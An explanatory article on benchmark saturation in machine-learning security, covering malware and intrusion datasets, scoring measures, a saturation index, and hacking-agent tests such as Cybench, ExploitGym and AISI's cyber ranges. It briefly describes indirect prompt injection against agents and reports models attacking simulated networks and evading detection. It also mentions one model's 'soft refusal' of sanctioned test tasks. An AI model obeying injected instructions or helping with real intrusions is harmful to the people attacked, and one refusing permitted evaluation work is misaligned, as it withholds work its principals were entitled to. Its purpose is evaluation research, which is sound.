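# Benchmark Saturation in Machine-Learning Security: How Datasets Become Too Easy and What Happens to Their Usefulness

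## What is a security benchmark, and when is it saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data, with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare different systems. In machine-learning security, those systems are programs that learn to recognise attacks, defences that shield an AI model from manipulation and, more recently, AI models that carry out attacks. Because everyone runs the same test, teams can compare their detectors without seeing each other's code. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems all score close to the maximum. A new system then has almost no room to do better, and the small differences that remain may be due to chance. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, that AI tests built to stay hard for years now reach saturation within months.

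### Attack data, defended models and hacking agents

Most security benchmarks are collections of data for classifiers, programs that sort items into classes such as malicious and harmless. Malware benchmarks consist of software files, intrusion benchmarks of network traffic records that mix attacks with ordinary connections, and vulnerability benchmarks of pieces of source code, some of which contain a security flaw. One large recent malware benchmark, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents. All of them first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did, even on a new scan a month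 or more later. They do not distribute the files, and a detector instead works from up to 2,568 numbers describing each one, such as the sizes of its parts and counts of suspicious strings.

Other benchmarks test whether a defence protects an AI model, usually a large language model working as an agent, which acts through tools such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker who cannot reach the model directly can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often this works. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary jobs in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and a program then checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. An ideal defence reduces the attack success rate to zero, but an agent that refuses all work would also score zero, so such benchmarks also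 report how many of the ordinary jobs the agent finishes. Defence tests can also supply data for classifiers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses recorded AgentDojo runs as data for detectors that look for signs of a hijack in the log of tool calls.

Finally, some benchmarks test an AI's hacking skill by having it act as the attacker. Many of them consist of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The best known is Cybench, with 40 tasks from four competitions for human hackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes how one version of it works. The agent gets a command line and Python inside a sealed environment and has three attempts to submit the flag. There is no partial credit, and the final score averages three runs over all tasks.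 *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists Cybench alongside the NYU CTF Bench, with about 200 tasks from a student competition, and ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn each of 898 inputs that trigger a flaw into a working attack.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Researchers train a classifier on one set of data and score it on a separate test set, because a model can fit its training data very closely and still do badly on new data. Error on the training data is therefore usually a poor guide to performance (Smith, Carbajal and colleagues, 2020, *Mind the Gap*). EMBER2024 splits its files by date. The training set contains 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set contains 606,000 files from the next 12 weeks, so detectors are tested only on newer files than those they learned from. Half of the test files are malicious. Joyce and colleagues also published a baseline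 model, a simple, untuned classifier whose score other detectors should beat.

The baseline gives every file a number, higher for more suspicious files, and the user picks a threshold above which a file counts as malicious. With the threshold at the point where the baseline wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files, it catches 94.48% of the malicious ones. In numbers of files, that comes to:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
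|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 286,274 | 16,726 | 303,000 |
| Harmless files | 3,030 | 299,970 | 303,000 |

Accuracy is the share of files the detector classified correctly, here 586,244 of 606,000, or 96.7%. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files it caught, here 94.48%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files it wrongly flagged, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 286,274 of 289,304, or 99%.

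Accuracy and precision depend on the share of files that are malicious, which is far higher in a test set that is half malware than on an office computer. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. With that mix of files, the EMBER2024 baseline, at the same threshold and with the same two rates, would have a precision of about 9%, or more than ten false alarms for every malicious file it caught. Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect in detectors of hijacked agents. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, a detector with a respectable ranking score produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one. In the eleven evaluations of such detectors that they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items.

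Two summary measures avoid the choice of a single threshold. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5, however rare the malicious items are, because each of the two rates behind it concerns only one class. PR AUC summarises precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate) over all thresholds. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows that a random detector's PR AUC equals the share of malicious items in the test, so readers need to know that share to judge a PR AUC. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which covers the search for malicious circuits hidden in chips, the best detector reached a PR AUC of 0.637. Guessing would have scored only 0.0063, because 0.63% of the circuit elements were malicious.

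McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that PR AUC is not always a better measure than ROC AUC when attacks are rare, although many researchers hold that it is. If the threshold is set at the score of each malicious item in turn, ROC AUC is one minus the average false positive rate over those thresholds, and PR AUC is the average precision. Correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours therefore raises ROC AUC by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but raises PR AUC more the nearer the pair is to the top. The choice between them depends on how people will use the detector. If an analyst reads only the few highest-scoring alerts of the day, mistakes at the top do the most harm and PR AUC fits. For a comparison with no particular use in view, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to prefer one correction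 to another.

ROC AUC and PR AUC can give very different impressions of the same detector. Joyce and colleagues tested their baseline on a challenge set, a separate test set meant to be hard. It combined 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had at first missed with the same 303,000 harmless files as before. ROC AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.954, and PR AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Because the harmless files did not change, the fall in ROC AUC is due entirely to harder malware. The chance that a harmless file outranks a malicious one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. PR AUC fell partly for the same reason and partly because malware made up only 2% of this test, compared with half of the ordinary one. Joyce and colleagues treat PR AUC as the more reliable figure and say that class imbalance distorts ROC AUC, but this seems only half right, since the imbalance also contributed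 to the fall in PR AUC.

How close a system appears to be to a perfect score also depends on the measure. On the ordinary test set, the baseline is 0.3 points short of perfect by ROC AUC, 3.3 points by accuracy and 5.5 points by the true positive rate at 1% false alarms. A field that reports only one of these measures can therefore appear closer to solving its problem, or further from it, than it is. In research on vulnerable code, the survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) found that 68 of 87 papers reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold into a single number. Seven reported ROC AUC and two reported PR AUC.

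### Saturated, stagnant or solved

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) charted 3,765 benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, but did not set a numerical criterion for saturation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when leading models score above 90% and the spread of scores among models of the same period shrinks towards zero. This criterion is easy to apply, but it does not account for the size of the test. A gap of one percentage point between two models is 100 answers on a test of 10,000 items, but less than one answer on a test of 35.

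*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems score close to its ceiling and the differences between their scores are no larger than chance could produce. Cybench is a clear security example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks that the company could run. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also scored 100%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 89%. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough about its strongest models.

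Akhtar and colleagues use the term stagnation for cases where the top systems score about the same but well below the maximum. Their example is LiveBench, a general test for language models whose makers regularly replace the questions. Its top five models score within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. The models may share a weakness that a new training method will remove, or the test may be noisy or contain faulty questions. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some plateaus are permanent. Mathematics benchmarks on which the leaders bunch together all have near-perfect top scores, whereas on most writing benchmarks the leaders bunch well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends on readers' taste, which no model can know in advance. Scores from a single date cannot show which plateaus are permanent. Akhtar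 and colleagues point to earlier benchmarks that began to separate models again once a new type of model arrived.

Their own definition blurs the distinction. They estimate the ceiling as the highest score any model has reached, so the leading model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 79% or 99%. The distinction holds only if "ceiling" means the best score the test allows, which is 100%, or slightly less if some labels are wrong.

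Saturation is separate from human-level performance. Models can score higher than humans and still differ measurably from one another, in which case the benchmark remains useful. Much security data has practically no human score, because it is impractical for an analyst to work through 606,000 files by hand.

Saturation also does not show that a task is solved. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark really measures the skill in question, convergence at the top may mean that systems have mastered it, but the same scores appear when a test has run out of hard items. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests hacking agents in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks, where an agent must find a way in and then spread from machine to machine. In June 2026 the best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the tasks on breaking into web applications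 and 31.7% of those that begin after the break-in. These were not the models that had scored 100% on Cybench, so the comparison is loose, but AI agents had clearly not mastered hacking in the year that Cybench became saturated.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models with equal scores can differ in ability. In its experiment, another language model compared records of how different models had solved the same easy items, including Cybench tasks. The experiment used only correct solutions, so the models' scores were identical by design. From the records alone, the researchers could predict how well each model would do on harder items, with about one-fifth the error of a guess that ignored the records.

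### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure the first of their two conditions with a saturation index, S, which runs from 0 to 1. They compute it from only the size of the test, n, and the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions. They go no lower than the fifth-best score because most of the leaderboards they studied cover only five to seven recent strong models.

1. Replace the number of test items by an effective size, the square root of n.
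2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores, that is, how far the gap would typically move by chance: SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ).
3. Divide the gap by this standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Compute S = exp(−R²).

If the five best systems score almost the same, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. As the gap between them grows beyond what chance would explain, S drops quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

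A test of 10,000 items has an effective size of 100. If the best system scores 99% and the fifth-best scores 98%, the sum s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0172. The gap of 0.01 between the two scores is 0.58 standard errors, so S = exp(−0.34), or about 0.71, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated.

Yet the fifth system made 200 mistakes and the best one 100. Nobody running these two systems would call them alike, and ordinary statistics agrees. With all 10,000 items in the formula in place of their square root, the standard error is ten times smaller, the gap is 5.8 standard errors wide, and S is practically zero. The whole difference comes from the exponent applied to the test size:

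| Exponent on n | Effective size | Standard error | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all items count) | 10,000 | 0.0017 | 5.8 | 0.000000000000002 | Very low |
| 0.5 (the default) | 100 | 0.017 | 0.58 | 0.71 | High |
| 0 (size ignored) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.058 | 0.997 | Very high |

Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the test size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full size the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. One can argue that they shouldn't, since a large test does separate close competitors better. But the textbook formula covers only the chance involved in which items were selected for the test. It leaves out label errors, which do not average away as a test grows. EMBER2024, for example, takes its labels from the verdicts of antivirus products, and if those products all miss the same kind of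 malware, adding a million files will not correct the error. This gives some support for the square root, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right exponent, so the choice is a compromise.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the compromise matters by recomputing the index for their 60 language-model benchmarks with the full test size. The ranking by saturation changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. When they ignored test size altogether, 23.3% kept it, and when they compared the first score with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. They conclude that the underlying signal is stable because most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label. That is fair for the ranking, but much too generous for any claim that a benchmark is highly saturated, including their main finding that 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation.

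The labels also fit the definition badly. Akhtar and colleagues treat two systems as statistically alike when the gap between them is at most 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% criterion. A gap of exactly that width gives S = 0.02, near the bottom of the "low" range. The paper uses Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general-knowledge test, as an example of a benchmark that still separates models well. Its top five models are spread over 11.4 points, which gives R = 1.23 and S = 0.22. Because R is below 1.96, those five models are statistically alike by the paper's own criterion. If all 2,500 questions are counted, however, the gap is nearly nine standard errors.

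Because the formula contains only the gap relative to chance, S is just as high for a stagnant benchmark as for a saturated one. LiveBench, for example, has an S of 0.99 with a top score of 79%. Anyone who uses the index also has to check the top score.

Applying it to security takes further care. The 60 benchmarks include none for malware, intrusion or hacking. The standard-error formula suits scores that average over separate items, such as accuracy, but ROC AUC averages over pairs of items and needs a different error estimate. The formula also fails at perfect scores. Two models with 100% on Cybench have a gap and a standard error of zero, so Akhtar and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A zero standard error would mean that luck played no part in the result, which is hard to believe with 35 tasks.

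## How do scores reach the ceiling?

Some security benchmarks are nearly saturated at release, because the simple baseline model published with them already makes almost no mistakes. Malware and intrusion datasets have mostly followed this pattern. Other benchmarks, including most tests of hacking agents, start out hard, and scores climb over months or years as better systems arrive.

### Malware datasets with near-perfect baselines

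EMBER, the first standard dataset for malware detection, came out in 2018. Its first version, now known as EMBER2017, had 900,000 training files and 200,000 test files, all Windows programs. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) put the ROC AUC of the EMBER2017 baseline at more than 0.999 and called performance on the dataset nearly saturated. At that score, the baseline rates a harmless file as more suspicious than a malicious one in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs.

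The makers of the next datasets tried to include harder malware. Joyce and colleagues report how the baselines did on them:

| Dataset | Files | Baseline ROC AUC | Wrongly ordered pairs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2017 | about 1 million | over 0.999 | under 10 |
| EMBER2018 | about 1 million | 0.996 | 40 |
| SOREL-20M | nearly 20 million | 0.998 | 20 |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 31 |

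The harder malware in EMBER2018 may well have had an effect, since its baseline made at least four times as many ranking errors as the EMBER2017 baseline. But errors were so rare that the score only fell from 0.999 to 0.996. The comparison is also rough, because the features describing each file changed between versions. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues report 0.9949 in one passage and 0.9969 elsewhere, a difference about as large as those between the datasets.

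These scores took little effort to reach. The EMBER2024 baseline is a LightGBM model, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Joyce and colleagues took its settings unchanged from the SOREL-20M baseline. The EMBER2024 model's ROC AUC is still within about 0.003 of the maximum, which leaves other researchers little room to improve on it.

EMBER2024's Windows files are easier to classify than its overall score suggests. On Windows programs alone, the kind of file in the three older datasets, the baseline's ROC AUC is 0.9982, practically the same as on SOREL-20M. The settings were also the same, but the malware is about five years newer and the baseline uses somewhat more numbers to describe each file. The overall score is lower mainly because of the other formats, which make up 11% of the test files. The baseline scores 0.9726 on Android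 apps, 0.9887 on Linux programs and 0.9878 on PDF documents. For those formats it has at most 696 numbers per file instead of 2,568.

Harang and Rudd suspected that EMBER2017 was nearly saturated because it was small, so they built a dataset with 12.7 million training files, 2.5 million validation files (for adjusting a model before the final test) and 4.2 million test files. The baseline still reached 0.998, so small size does not seem to have been the main reason for the high score. After all, more training data usually improves a detector.

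A large test set helps at very low false positive rates, which matter because a detector on a real network scans huge numbers of harmless files. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, SOREL-20M's 2,834,441 harmless test files should produce about 2,834 false alarms, and chance typically moves that count by about 53, or 2%. With 100,000 harmless test files, half of EMBER2017's test set, the expected count is 100 and the typical error is 10%. At one false alarm in 10,000, the typical error is 6% for SOREL-20M and 32% for EMBER2017. Harang and Rudd found in their own work that three to four million files were enough to rank models reliably, and they saw significant room for improvement at these low rates. A field that compares detectors by their catch rate at one false alarm in 10,000 can therefore keep using SOREL-20M after its ROC AUC has stopped being informative.

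Whether scores reach the ceiling also depends on the task. Joyce and colleagues used the EMBER2024 files to train a second LightGBM model to identify a malicious file's family, the group of programs with which it shares code or origin. The model chose among 2,358 families and was right 67.97% of the time. With each family counted equally, its F1 score was only 0.44, because many families have too few files to learn from. Detection scores are near the ceiling even though the same files are hard to tell apart by family and the baseline detector does far worse on malware that antivirus products at first missed.

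### The usual course of an intrusion-detection paper

Near-perfect scores are just as common in research on network attacks. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, DSN 2023) reports that in most papers, researchers propose a new machine-learning detector, train and test it on one or more public datasets, and get precision and recall close to 1. Going by these results, intrusion detection has no room left for improvement, yet successful attacks are in the news every day. Catillo and colleagues draw on their knowledge of the literature and did not count papers, so they cannot say how many fit this pattern.

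The reference paper for CICIDS2017, an intrusion-detection dataset, had more than 2,300 citations by April 2023. The dataset contains simulated office traffic from 25 users, mixed with attacks that its makers staged. A flooding attack called DoS Hulk accounts for 230,124 records, while an attack that plants scripts in web pages accounts for 652 and the Heartbleed attack, which reads a server's memory, accounts for 11. A detector that caught every Hulk record and missed every record of the other two would still have a recall of 99.7% on the three together.

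Catillo and colleagues give an invented example of even more misleading headline figures. A test contains 100 normal records and 10,000 attack records. The detector catches 9,900 of the attacks and wrongly flags 50 of the normal records, so its recall and precision are both about 0.99 even though it flags half of all normal traffic. In a second example, 9,900 of the 10,000 attack records are of type A, and types B and C have 50 each. One detector catches every type A record and no others. Another catches 9,800 of type A and all of types B and C. Both have a recall of 0.99, although the second is clearly better.

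Scores can reach the ceiling this way without any progress in detection. Researchers who add layers to a neural network cannot show an advantage on such a test, because simpler detectors already score close to the maximum. Catillo and colleagues complain that the proposals keep getting more complex anyway, with some networks taking weeks or months to tune for a single dataset, and that hardly any of them end up in use.

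### Cybench's climb

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from human competitions. Its hardest tasks had taken teams of experts nearly 25 hours, according to AI World, and early Claude models solved about 17% of the set. Successive versions of Claude Opus 4 scored in the 60s, 70s and 90s, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 100%. In that model's system card, Anthropic called Cybench saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression."

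Section 3 of Anthropic's later system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, shows scores rising from 89% for Opus 4.5 to 96% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6. These are pass@1 scores, the average success rate in a single attempt. AI World reports the Opus 4.6 score as pass@30, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in 30 attempts.

If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@10 is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and its pass@30 is 96%. A benchmark can therefore look saturated at pass@30 even when most single attempts fail. On Cybench, Opus 4.6 scores 100% by either measure.

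Some people who build hacking agents gave up on the public tests earlier. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which attacks its clients' systems to test them, said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 Slater's team regarded those tests as "totally saturated." Because an agent's score also depends on the software around the model, a specialist company can plausibly reach the ceiling before a laboratory that uses a plain setup. Slater was judging only the tests available then, and harder ones such as ExploitGym came out later.

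Whether Cybench is saturated depends on who is taking it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), dated May 2026, compares four models whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | Easy (14 tasks) | Medium (18) | Hard (8) | All 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 (17.5%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 (25%) |
| Code World Model | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 (25%) |
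| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 (27.5%) |

These are pass@10 scores, a more generous measure than Anthropic's, but Meta gave the models only a command line and Python and stopped each attempt after 15 minutes. Meta says the time limit prevented almost no successes. It also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a task without doing it. Meta calls this a soft refusal, and it may have lowered that model's score.

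Three months before the report appeared, Opus 4.6 had solved every Cybench task Anthropic could run, so Meta's interpretation of the results as a sign of the limits of frontier models in professional-level hacking was already out of date. The four models in the comparison date from 2025, and Code World Model, at 32 billion parameters, is fairly small. The table does show that weaker models can still have plenty of room to improve on a saturated benchmark.

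The benchmark doesn't rank these four models very well, though. The gap between the best and the worst is four tasks, or about 1.1 standard errors counting all 40 tasks, so luck could easily explain it. On at least 18 of the tasks, every model failed all ten of its attempts, and a task that no model solves is as little help in ranking them as a task that every model solves.

### One model, scores from 25% to 93%

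By the summer of 2026 a single model could be near the ceiling of one hacking benchmark and far below that of another. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, or shared it, on all four of the hacking benchmarks they looked at. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains what each of them requires:

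| Benchmark | Test items | What counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws, of which OpenAI runs 34 | Achieving one of eight attack goals, such as reading files | 93% |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past software flaws | Making the program crash through the described flaw | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser | Partial credit for up to 16 steps towards running the attacker's code | about 70% |
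| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | Running the attacker's code through the described flaw | 25% in two hours, 35% in six |

Part of the spread in scores reflects how much of an attack the agent has to carry out. CyberGym requires only crashing a program, which is often the first step towards taking it over, whereas ExploitGym requires the takeover itself. The percentages also aren't directly comparable because 100% is out of reach on some of these tests. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in its test set allow an attacker to run code. If the ceiling is 65%, GPT-5.6 Sol's 35% is just over half of the highest possible score.

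CyberGym has a similar problem. Epoch AI found that about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which puts the ceiling near 95%, and it suspects the real ceiling is lower. The prompt does not make clear that only the described flaw counts, and a model that crashes the program through a different flaw gets no credit. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some crash in more than 95% of cases. Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially saturated in June 2026, so the 83.6% score in August may leave little or no room for improvement. The raw scores probably make CVE-Bench look closer to saturation than CyberGym, but it is not clear that it is.

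Newer results replaced the August figures about a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the new model saturated ExploitBench with a score of 100%. On ExploitGym it reached 42.4%, about two-thirds of the estimated ceiling, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. When OpenAI tested it on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, it scored 39.0%.

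Irregular, an outside evaluator, saw the same unevenness within one collection of tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. An average over the three groups would have shown steady progress, even though two scores could rise no further and the third had barely changed.

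### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds cyber ranges to test how far an AI agent can get in attacking a whole network by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company, and the agent has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI gave seven models the same allowance of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22. Raising the allowance to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

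In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Models had gone from completing under two steps to completing the full range in about 20 months. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that had stopped every earlier model, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly complete The Last Ones, while the best open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months.

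AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak path that AISI planted for the agent to find. The security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped design it.

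The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company divides its Windows accounts and computers among three separately managed networks, for office work, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each computer for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agent starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and network access but no company password. Its only instruction is to recover the scrambled password (the hash) of the main administrator account on the research network.

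| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer." Besides trying known tricks, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them, and wrote or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

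The two newer models saturated Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, just as baselines saturated the malware datasets on release. But the malware baselines were simple programs, while the newer models are some of the strongest AI models in the world, and an older model that could nearly finish The Last Ones had made no progress on Zero Energy. That seems to me clear evidence of a real gain in skill.

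The test is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Automatic protection was running, but no human or AI defender responded to the agent. A set of Windows defences that includes Credential Guard, which protects stored passwords, was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that build up in a real organisation. Some of those missing parts would have given the attacker more openings, so not every difference made the test easier.

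A misconfigured router in the range also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, which removed a whole stage of the planned attack. GPT-5.6 Sol probably faced the same router and still failed, in which case the error alone does not explain the result. But because of the error, nobody knows how the GPT-6 models would have done on the range AISI meant to build. AISI adds that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results.

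Irregular wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every finished run. Both statements can be true because the network AISI used had Credential Guard turned off and no one monitoring it, so it was not fully hardened.

### Why small tests jump from floor to ceiling

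Zero Energy is one task, and each run either recovers the password hash or does not. A model that can do it reliably scores 100%, and one that cannot do it scores zero. Twelve runs give only a rough measure of reliability on this network. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they would not show how the model would do on a different network. AISI would need more ranges to test that, and each takes several months of work.

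Long attacks add to the effect, because the agent needs every step to go right. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and that the agent has the same chance of success at each step and cannot go back after a failure. Its chance of finishing is then that chance multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Success at each step | Finishes in one attempt | Finishes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
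| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |

An agent that improves from 90% to 98% at each step has made a modest gain by any test of single steps, but its rate of complete attacks goes from 3% to 52%. With a best-of-ten score the jump is from 29% to practically 100%. The two versions of Mythos Preview, with three and six complete runs out of ten, correspond to about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. (With only ten runs each, that difference could itself be luck.)

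Real agents can retry a step that fails, and real steps differ in difficulty, so the table is only a rough guide. Often one step is much harder than the rest. An agent that lacks the skill for it fails every time, however good it is at everything else, and the next model to have that skill may succeed nearly every time. The account of models designing experiments and building tools on Zero Energy fits this explanation better than a slow improvement at every step, though AISI's results don't settle it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The Decoder notes that a failed run on AISI's ranges may mean that the model lacks the hacking skill, or that it cannot keep to a plan through a long attack.

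Partial credit makes scores rise more gradually. On The Last Ones, AISI could count steps, so it saw models getting further for a year and a half before any of them finished. Meta's report describes a similar case with ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. None of the four models took over any of the machines, so each scored zero on full takeovers, but on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps. Meta supplied the result of any step a model failed so that it could go on to the next. Counting steps is harder on a range like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route and so had no ready-made list of steps to score.

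A spread of difficulty also slows saturation. Cybench's tasks range from ones that Meta's four models could often solve to ones that had taken human experts a full day, and its scores rose through the 60s, 70s and 90s. If all 40 tasks had been about equally hard, models would have solved most of them at about the same time, and the benchmark would have gone from nearly useless to saturated within one or two model releases.

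## Why are so many test items easy?

If every system solves the same 950 items on a 1,000-item benchmark, only the other 50 help compare them. A system that solves 35 of those 50 scores 98.5%, and one that solves 25 scores 97.5%, so a 20-point gap on the hard items becomes a one-point gap overall. If every system solved the same 990 items, a 20-point gap on the remaining 10 would shrink to 0.2 points overall.

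### KDD Cup 99

The classic case is KDD Cup 99, for many years the most widely used dataset for testing intrusion detectors. Its records come from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that simulated network traffic at Air Force bases. The training set has 4,898,431 connection records and the test set 311,027. Each record has 41 values, such as the number of failed logins, and a label marking it as normal or as a particular type of attack.

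The attacks fall into four categories. Denial-of-service attacks overload a machine so that it cannot serve its users, and probes scan a network for weak points. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine. In a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account takes full control of the machine.

Most of the KDD Cup 99 data consists of denial-of-service attacks. In *A Robust Comparison of the KDDCup99 and NSL-KDD IoT Network Intrusion Detection Datasets*, Sapre, Ahmadi and Islam (2019) counted 391,458 of them among the 494,021 records (79%) in the ready-made 10% sample of the training set. The sample has 1,126 remote-to-local attacks and only 52 user-to-root attacks. In the test set, two floods named Smurf and Neptune account for more than 71% of the records, according to *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009).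 Other tools easily detect such volumes of traffic, so a learning detector isn't needed for these two attacks.

Floods also produce many identical records. When Tavallaee and colleagues kept one copy of each record, the training set shrank by 78% and the test set by 75%. The attacks shrank far more than the normal traffic. In the training set, 93% of the attack records were repeats, compared with 16% of the normal ones, so each distinct attack record appeared 15 times on average. Without the repeats, attacks fell from 80% of the training set to 24%. (Copies that sit in both the training and the test set cause a further problem, leakage, because a model can simply remember them.)

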